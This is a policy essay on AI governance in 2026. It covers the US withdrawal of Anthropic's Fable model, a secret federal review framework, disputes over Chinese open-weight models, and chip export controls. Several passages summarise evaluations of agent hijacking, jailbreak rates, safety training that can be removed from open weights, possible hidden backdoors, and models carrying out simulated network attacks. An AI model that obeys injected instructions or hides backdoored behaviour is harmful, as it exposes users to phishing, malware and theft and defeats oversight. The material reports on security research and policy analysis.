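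Critics also complained that the government had singled out one company, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The Pentagon was already in a court fight with Anthropic after trying to label it a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. Because the letter was private and stated no standard, outsiders cannot rule out a political motive, though these events do not prove one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a similar point about setting policy by letter.

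Hardly anyone in the dispute thought the government should have no such power. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something like this days before the letter arrived. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for proportionate remedies between those two extremes. One such remedy might resemble the new filter. If officials had been able to order a repair by a certain date, or order Anthropic to block one kind of request, Fable could have stayed available to people writing letters or doing their accounts.

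Officials would still need to know how serious a given weakness is. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate each method of bypassing a model's safeguards by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June case would score low on added ability. A common scale would at least give the two sides a shared measure of severity, though governments may not want the companies they supervise to write it.

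### What customers and allies took from it

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used the withdrawn model. Most could fall back on its older models, so the typical user lost quality and time. Businesses that had built products around Fable, such as Legion, had more to lose. When the model returned, it was slightly worse for programmers because the new filter blocked more harmless requests and passed them to the older Opus 4.8.

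Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality. A provider with such controls could comply with a similar order by blocking only foreign users, instead of shutting everyone out again. That would make the order far less disruptive in the US, and so easier to issue, which would leave the Nairobi hospital's access less secure.

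Allied governments had more reason than most to feel slighted. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. CEPA, a think tank focused on transatlantic relations, reports that the shutdown angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors, and that the sudden reversal left American policy unclear.

The episode strengthened the case for domestic control, which South Korea and others were already pursuing. It cannot have helped the administration, which was collecting proposals for its AI exports programme in the same month. A foreign ministry that was offered a complete American AI package in July could reasonably ask what would happen if Commerce sent another letter.

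Defenders can point out that the interruption lasted 18 days and that the government lifted it once Anthropic had made changes. That is less reassuring for a customer who has moved an essential service onto a hosted model than for one who uses AI for convenience, because the next interruption may come with no more warning than the last. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude more broadly from the affair that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States would do better to regulate it at home.

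### The August framework

The voluntary framework called for in the June order was ready by the deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with representatives of more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The White House did not publish it, and attendees could not photograph or scan it, so the companies that are supposed to follow it have to rely partly on memory.

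The known details of the framework come from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase. The definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean", according to one source quoted in another Axios *Scoop* (2026).

A participating developer gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days, and officials have asked for versions as close to launch as possible. Officials from several parts of the government review the model, with no single office in charge. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit even its own employees' access. Restricting staff access to the newest model for a month is a considerable burden for a company that improves its models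 every few weeks.

The framework leaves open models out and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This follows from its design, which relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". American developers of open models are still uneasy, and smaller laboratories told Fortune (2026) that buyers might come to prefer closed models with the government's implied approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework's text published.

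The government has a fair reason to classify the test, because a published list of dangerous abilities would help attackers and let developers train their models to look harmless. That reason hardly justifies hiding how a company applies, who decides and how long a decision takes. A start-up that did not attend the August meeting cannot find out whether its next model is covered.

Companies are also under pressure to comply with the "voluntary" arrangement. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the path laid out in June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the result is a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Most companies will probably cooperate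 despite the June letter's weak legal basis, because they would lose weeks of sales before they could test it in court.

The government has also become involved in choosing early users. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for the partners in Glasswing and Daybreak, through a new programme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House insisted participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Quartz (2026), summarising the CNBC report, describes Gold Eagle as a central body that would decide which partners get each new model.

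This may be the year's most important change for foreigners. Anthropic had been willing to admit organisations in over fifteen countries. In August, Axios' sources did not know whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. Conner's October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), still lists as unresolved which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with other governments.

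Congress could replace the current arrangement with a published law. In the summer, five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its standards and its reasons for the June order, and members of both parties backed a House bill called the FRONTIER Act. Such a law would make governance more democratic for Americans, because they could vote out the people who wrote it. Users abroad, such as the hospital in Nairobi, could read the rules but would still have no say in them.

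As of December 2026, access to American hosted models has two tiers. The hospital can use the public Fable models as long as Anthropic serves Kenya and the US government does not object. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists through its trusted access programmes. If the hospital's security staff wanted to use Mythos to check their network, they could apply to Anthropic, but they could not find out from any published rule whether a US official also had to agree.

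## July to November 2026: the dispute over Chinese models anyone can download

The White House's August framework left out open models, and by then the strongest open models were Chinese. In late July, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on them. A ban would limit what Americans could use from China, whereas American policy until then had mostly limited what foreigners could get from the United States.

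### The models and the companies that use them

Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis' index when it launched on 16 July, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Ferrari, 2026, *The best AI you can own is Chinese*). K3's main open rivals were also Chinese. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had published GLM-5.2 in June, and DeepSeek's V4 and MiniMax's M3 were not far behind it. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and promised to release its weights. The largest Western open model, Inkling from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had 975 billion parameters and trailed the Chinese leaders.

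At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max would take up 1.2 terabytes, so like K3 it needs a server with several of the newest chips. Most people who run Chinese models themselves use much smaller ones, often distilled from the large ones. Laptops with 128 gigabytes of memory, which manufacturers planned to sell from the autumn, can hold a model of about 120 billion parameters.

Two House committees spent seven months asking American companies how they used downloadable Chinese models, and their chairmen reported on 20 November. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, and neither it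 nor Airbnb had paid any Chinese developer.

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Customers who preferred to avoid Chinese AI had no easy way to know they were using it.

### The accusation of copying

In April 2026 the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation of American models, and the House opened an inquiry the following week (MeriTalk, *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*). Anthropic had already made a similar accusation against three Chinese laboratories. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

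The agencies accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly got around regional blocks through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

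The dates make that last claim possible but limit its scope. Before K3's launch, Fable had been on general sale for about three days in June and two weeks in July. Moonshot could have collected answers for post-training in that time, but hardly enough to pre-train a model of K3's size. Billions of tokens is little compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. A few billion tokens of good worked solutions can still improve a model a lot, but the quantities alone don't establish the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development.

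The advisory also contains at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both models came out after that period, and DeepSeek had already published R1 in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for anyone to run. These details suggest caution about the advisory's claims of which models were used to train which others, but they don't refute its main charge, which Anthropic's account of its own logs supports.

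Supporters of restrictions argue that using the models rewards the copying. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that the alleged wrongs were fraudulent access to hosted models and chip smuggling, and a developer can commit both without publishing its weights. Airbnb and DoorDash also paid nothing for the models, so their use is hard to call a reward. The argument does have some force for Moonshot, which gains reputation from American users and earns money from large companies that resell K3 under a separate agreement.

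The agencies advised American developers to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. The advisory's summary did not recommend a ban. Altering answers would interfere directly with the copying, but legitimate customers mistaken for distillers would get worse answers without knowing why.

Ferrari points out that American laboratories forbid customers to distil their models into competing ones, but while Western developers of open models mostly obey, Chinese developers face little enforcement. Thinking Machines has disclosed that it used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in some of Inkling's training. If K2.5 was trained on the outputs of American models, Inkling learned from them indirectly. Ferrari wants legislation to stop American laboratories from banning distillation, at least by American companies. That would help Western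 developers of open models but hurt the companies whose models they distilled.

### Censorship and weak security

The most detailed published evidence of how the models behave comes from CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. It used 19 benchmarks, including public tests and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

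| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost at similar performance | One US model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 |
| Hijacking of agents | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
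| Jailbreaking | With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for US models |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |

The hijacking result matters most to businesses. An agent that reads email or web pages may come across text written to take control of it. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. A company that gives a model access to customer accounts has reason to care that one model follows such instructions far more often than another.

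The jailbreaking figure is a fair warning to someone building a public chatbot, but it is less useful for deciding whether to ban downloads. A determined attacker with any model's weights can train the refusals away, so a better score would have protected the public less than it seems.

CAISI's tests don't support as broad a conclusion as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew from them, that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tested one Chinese developer's models from 2025, and some of the findings were out of date by the following spring. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI found the model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

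The risk of user data reaching China depends at least as much on where a model runs as on who made it. DeepSeek's app sends what users type to China, but when an operator runs DeepSeek's weights on a server in Dallas, data leaves the server only if the operator's own software sends it. The House chairmen accept that hosting the models in the United States substantially reduces this risk.

An operator can also change the model. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. Censorship is therefore a weak reason to stop people from downloading a model. It is a good reason not to use an unaltered model in a school or a newsroom, though it would rarely affect the Nairobi hospital's referral letters.

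Concerns about hidden behaviour are harder to resolve. In a letter to Lutnick, the Republican senator Tom Cotton warns that Chinese models may contain backdoors and that auditing gives only limited assurance (Cotton, 2026). He also cites research by the contractor Booz Allen to argue that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for American users. Evaluators can find bad responses to the prompts they try, but they cannot prove that no other prompt would trigger one. This is also true of American models, but Beijing can put pressure on Moonshot, and a court in California has little power over the company.

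That makes it reasonable to keep Chinese models out of weapons software and power stations, where a rare failure could be catastrophic and the buyer can afford an alternative, but it is a weak reason to stop a hotel-booking site from using one to summarise complaints. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for models of any origin, which would catch some faults but not a well-hidden backdoor.

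### Dependence

In the foreword to their report, the chairmen compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They recall that small and rural phone companies still bought the equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to trace than radios because developers can adapt them, rename them and embed them in other products.

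The chairmen are right about tracing, as Composer 2 shows, but replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing a phone network. DoorDash told the committees it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately. It estimated six months for one model embedded in a larger system, which is the chairmen's best evidence that replacement can be difficult. A company that waited until most of its models were embedded this way would have serious trouble replacing them.

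Moonshot cannot switch off a copy of its model in Texas, but it can change the licence for later versions or stop publishing them. The chairmen note that some new licences are already stricter and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best models.

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not settled how to balance openness and control. In a July speech that foreign commentators read as an endorsement of open source, President Xi also called for secure and controllable AI. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an essay published in October by the Center for a New American Security, treats China's new draft export controls as a sign of a possible shift away from openness.

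If Chinese companies stopped publishing open-weight models, the stakes for AI sovereignty would be higher in countries with no good alternative of their own. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, published in the newsletter consensusdrift, gives figures for 40 national model projects that disclosed their method. Its author also co-wrote the think tank's index of national AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 projects, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and four combined that with training from scratch. Without new Chinese models, some of those projects would have to find their next base model elsewhere.

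Dependence on China is a reason for governments to want more suppliers of open models. An American ban on Chinese models might give American developers more customers, but it would not by itself create another supplier. Dependence on China also does not justify restricting open models from every country. Just Security published a warning in August that shutting down American open-weight development would send the world's users to Chinese models.

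### Models that nobody can recall

The biggest worry about releasing models that cannot be recalled is that people will use them for cyberattacks, and tests in 2026 added to that worry. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It then tested K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI reported that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures progress through the steps of building an attack on a software flaw. GLM-5.2 scored lower. K3 was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards did not stop it from working on the attacks.

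In a second test, the evaluators gave K3 a foothold in a simulated company network and asked it to complete a 32-step attack. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it succeeded once in ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate, since one success would be unsurprising at any true rate from about 1 to 40 per cent. The network was also deliberately vulnerable. Even a low success rate matters, however, because an attacker can try many networks.

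Z.ai's August model, GLM-5.3, more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that it has the same base as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to post-training, which improved its cyber skills faster than the company had expected. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and gave selected partners access first.

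An AI governance researcher told Baptista and Chen that this was apparently the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. The delay resembles the staged release that Seger and colleagues recommended in 2023, though on a very short timetable. It also has the problem they described, since users can remove Z.ai's controls once the model is published. The House chairmen put the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier.

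The chairmen cite recent attacks in South Korea as a warning. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool driven by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are better evidence of harm than anything available in the 2024 debate, but they leave open the marginal-risk question of whether the attacker could have succeeded with another model.

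Supporters of open release answer that defenders need equally capable models to find the flaws first, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to favour attackers. Neither side has good evidence about which group would benefit more over a year or longer. A bank with a strong security team will probably gain from K3, while a small hospital that never checks its software for flaws will mostly be exposed to attacks by others who use the model.

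A ban on American use would do little about any of this, because someone attacking a Korean bank doesn't need an American cloud account and won't be deterred by an American procurement rule. The fact that a published model can't be recalled is a strong reason to influence what developers publish, but a poor reason to stop law-abiding companies from using models that are already public.

### What each instrument can reach

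Governments first acted against the apps for Chinese models. In 2025 Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app for unlawfully sending users' data to China. Italy blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, and Australia and several US agencies barred the app from official devices. Ferrari notes that these measures all depend on the data leaving the country, so they don't apply to a model running on local hardware.

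US officials have discussed several broader measures. According to Axios, the administration considered an executive order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered supply-chain restrictions and using the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.

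| Instrument | What it can reach after publication | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| App ban | The developer's own service and the data sent to it | Copies running anywhere else |
| Procurement ban | Government offices and their contractors | Private companies and users abroad |
| Hosting ban or liability | American cloud services | Private servers and foreign hosts |
| Entity List | Chips, software and technology sold to the developer | A file that anyone can download |
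| Financial sanctions | Payments to the developer and contracts with it | Users who need no contract |
| Licensing by capability | Later releases and services within the country's jurisdiction | Files already public and developers abroad |

The Entity List is of limited use against models that have already been released. Zhipu is on the list, and anyone can still download its GLM-5.3. Listing a company makes it harder for it to buy what it needs for its next model, but blocking Americans from using its existing models would require another rule.

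Sanctions could do more to restrict hosting, because K3's licence requires large resellers to sign an agreement with Moonshot. An American cloud provider that could not lawfully sign one would have to drop K3 or break the licence. Lawfare reported in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table".

Limits on hosting would probably affect more people's access than any other item in the table, because few organisations own a server that can hold K3. The Nairobi hospital could switch from an American host to one in Kenya or Europe if it found one at a reasonable price, while an American start-up would need its own machines or a smaller model. Liability would have a similar effect if hosts could not get insurance. If it applied only to breaches caused by negligence, hosts might invest in testing instead.

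A procurement ban reaches fewer people but is easier to justify and enforce, since a government can choose what it buys. It works only if suppliers know what is in their products. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models in a product and where they came from. Ferrari proposes something similar for the catalogues through which companies such as Microsoft distribute models. The record would be useful even without a ban, though a developer who had already concealed a Chinese model could also omit it from the record.

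Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, although limiting them does not stop people from running small versions on a laptop.

### What the First Amendment may forbid

No court has settled whether model weights are speech under the US Constitution. Rozenshtein, the law professor who later examined the Fable order, took up the question in a 2024 paper. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine.

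Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they are made from expression and model expression. Any content-based restriction would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove a compelling need and choose a narrow remedy.

Even if weights are not speech, the form of a rule can create legal problems. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publication. American courts treat such requirements with great suspicion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that any licensing system should include free-speech protections whatever the courts decide. In other licensing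 cases, courts have wanted clear standards, short deadlines and quick judicial review.

Moonshot, a foreign company publishing from abroad, has little claim to American free-speech rights, but its American users have a better one. In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) relies on the right to receive information regardless of its source. The Supreme Court applied that right to communist propaganda from abroad in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), striking down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver it. A ban on a model justified by the political opinions in its answers would look uncomfortably similar to that law.

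The government's best precedent for a ban is the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding the law requiring TikTok's sale. The Court relied largely on China's ability to collect Americans' data. That reasoning applies well to DeepSeek's app but poorly to a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's American servers, because no data goes to Alibaba. To ban the Qwen copy, the government would have to rely on security flaws instead, and show why a ban was needed when testing or a warning might be enough.

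Procurement bans carry the least constitutional risk, and a law against publishing weights carries the most. Limits on commercial hosting fall in between, and their chances in court would depend on whether they regulated a security practice or the model's content.

### Who wanted what

On 24 July, a day after reporters questioned OpenAI's president about a possible ban, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, the original version of which is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights expand access, increase competition and give customers control of their data. They conceded that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The letter does not mention China, so its signatories could oppose a ban without defending Moonshot.

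More than 200 other organisations soon signed. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Forlini is sceptical of their motives. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs an open model, and would gain customers besides the large laboratories that are now designing their own chips. Start-ups want cheap models that they can alter. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said that Chinese models "apply some price pressure", which everyone paying for AI would welcome. OpenAI had recently had to limit a release at the government's request and had reason to fear more intervention. DoorDash signed while the House committees were investigating its use of Chinese models.

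An interest in the outcome does not make the letter's arguments wrong, and its claims about price and control match what Airbnb and DoorDash do. Its claim that openness makes AI safer, which Amodei singled out, is the weakest, because the published tests of K3 and GLM-5.3 suggest that these models make attackers more capable.

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote on 27 July that banning open models would be protectionist and ineffective. He asked instead for limits on chip exports to China, action against distillation, and stronger safety tests for both open and closed models. His proposal targets what a model can do rather than where it comes from. It would also suit Anthropic, which sells closed models, already tests them extensively and competes with the laboratories that would lose chips. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a similar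 position from outside the industry. It calls a ban a terrible idea but says open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

Jurisdiction limits what testing by capability can achieve. The United States could require a safety test before Thinking Machines published a model, but not before Moonshot did. It could require K3 to pass the test before American hosts served it, but the file would remain available to everyone else. If the rule bound only American developers, the dangerous open models might all be foreign.

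Some critics oppose open weights on economic grounds. Truth on the Market responds to Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called them "inherently decelerationist", arguing that free models discourage investment in better ones. That could become true if free models came close enough to the frontier to take most paying customers, but there was little sign of it in July, when Nvidia put $5 billion into the secretive laboratory Safe Superintelligence.

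The Defense Department already barred its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek. In his letter of 29 July, Cotton asked Lutnick to extend such rules to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government, keep strict controls on chips, and support an open American alternative. Defence contractors use Cursor to write software, so under the proposal they would have to stop or find out exactly what was inside it. Private companies without government work could still use Chinese models.

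The House chairmen took a similar position in November. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contracts and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. The chairmen also cite a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek. The tender shows that the model is useful to an army, which could equally download an American one, but it provides little evidence about the risk to Airbnb.

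Chinese commentators treated the inquiry as protectionism. Experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, called it politically driven and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. The cost prediction is plausible, since the chairmen admit that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

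### What had been decided by December 2026

The United States does not appear to have adopted a general ban on downloading, using or hosting Chinese open models. The chairmen's recommendations are not law, and their call for a bar on federal contract work implies that no government-wide bar existed in late November. The restrictions known to be in force cover particular agencies, their contractors and official devices, and most concern DeepSeek.

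An American company can therefore still download K3, adapt it and build a product on it, subject to Moonshot's licence. A defence contractor cannot use DeepSeek, and would be unwise to build a new system on Qwen while Congress is considering a wider rule. The hospital in Nairobi can run any of these models on Kenyan servers, and none of the American measures under discussion would take away a copy the hospital already had.

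## 2026: new limits on chips, rented computing and Chinese technology exports

The US government could not recall Kimi K3, but it could still limit the chips Moonshot would use to train a successor. American chip controls had served that purpose since 2022. During 2026 the government loosened them for some sales to China and tightened them for Chinese companies that use chips outside China. In October China drafted its own export controls.

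### From the chip's location to its user

The 2022 controls depended mainly on a chip's destination. An exporter needed a licence to send NVIDIA's best chips to China but not to Malaysia. A Chinese company could therefore have a middleman divert chips from Malaysia to China. It could also use chips in Malaysia, either by buying them for a subsidiary there or by renting somebody else's.

Renting works because a developer doesn't need physical access to the machines. It uploads its code and training data, runs the job over a network for some weeks and downloads the finished weights. Customs checks on the chips' locations would not detect this, because the chips stay where their paperwork says they are.

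American law allowed this because the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2009 advice on remote use also covered rented computing power, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains. Chinese companies made use of this. iFlyTek, for example, rented NVIDIA's A100 chips through third parties, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy chips directly.

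Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, supplies Chinese customers with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Singapore's government has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is checking whether anyone re-exported chips and whether its law permitted that. American officials depend heavily on other governments' customs records once a chip has left the United States.

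To see what changed in 2026, suppose a company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has a parent in Shenzhen and wants 1,000 NVIDIA H200 chips. At half their peak speed, those chips could pre-train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about 11 weeks. The company can buy or rent them.

### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials, who had refused licence applications for these sales by default (a "presumption of denial"), would now consider each one on its merits.

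A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, or how fast it reads data from memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, about 15,800, but its faster memory makes it better at serving models. NVIDIA's newer B200 is well above the limit.

The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed to fill one. Exports of a given chip to China, measured in computing power, are also capped at half the amount sold for use in the United States since that chip went on sale. If American customers had bought a million H200s, half a million could go to China, ten times the ordinary ceiling the January 2025 rule set for India. The cap will stop growing once American customers move on to newer chips.

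An independent American laboratory must also check each shipment in the United States, though it needs to test only a sample. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) notes that chips imported for testing would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff that began on the same day as the rule, so the testing requirement would also raise money.

The conditions also bar military and intelligence users from receiving the chips or accessing them remotely. The seller must list any customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places who will rent computing on the chips.

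If the buyer is a cloud company, the seller must also verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user not named in the application, unless the bureau agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a developer that rents licensed H200s in China from publishing the weights it trains on them, because publication makes them available to everyone, but the rule does not specify whether publication counts as a transfer. Either way, American officials would struggle to check which chips in China had been used to train a particular model.

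The new policy does not help the company in Johor, because it covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers everywhere else. The parent might therefore get 1,000 H200s in Shenzhen, but its subsidiary in Johor would probably be refused. The bureau did not explain the difference. It is hard to justify on security grounds, because American officials have some chance of getting a Malaysian data centre inspected and almost no chance of inspecting a Chinese one.

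### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, three days before the H200 rule took effect, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. An earlier version had passed the House in September 2024 and stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and Republican and Democratic senators introduced a companion bill that December.

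The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access as well as for exports. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from another location. Both deliberate and negligent access could count, but the Commerce Secretary would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

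The House bill would give the bureau the power to require licences, but the bureau would then have to write rules setting out which items and users need them. The bill by itself would not forbid the Johor company to rent anything. Latham & Watkins point out that the power would cover not only AI chips but a wide range of other controlled goods, software and technology. The Senate version is more specific about purpose and lists the training of models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or abusive surveillance.

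Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that the bureau "has no authority to require a license" when a foreigner trains a model on rented American chips. In mid-November the Associated Press reported approval by the House only. By then the administration had decided to act without the bill.

### The May guidance on Chinese parents

Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies wherever the company will use the chips.

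In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations and merged it into the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later the bureau promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Sellers could reasonably wonder whether that promise also covered the older requirement. If it did, the Johor company could have bought its chips freely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026, states that the promise had applied only to buyers without a parent company in China or another embargoed country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes this as closing an ambiguity left by the rollback. The answer could already be found in the January H200 rule, but sellers had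 evidently kept asking.

The guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to go on using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice", provided they were otherwise following the regulations. It also did not restrict renting, so the Johor company, which needed a licence to buy 1,000 H200s in June 2026, could still rent the same chips from a neighbour.

### The November rule

The bureau limited that option in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the rule that also repealed the Diffusion Rule. The rule covers data centres "wherever located" if they serve companies headquartered in countries under US arms embargoes. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead described limits on data centres in those countries, which is a much smaller group. The rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published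 it. Associated Press had reported on 16 November, the day the bureau put the text on public display, that it had taken effect immediately.

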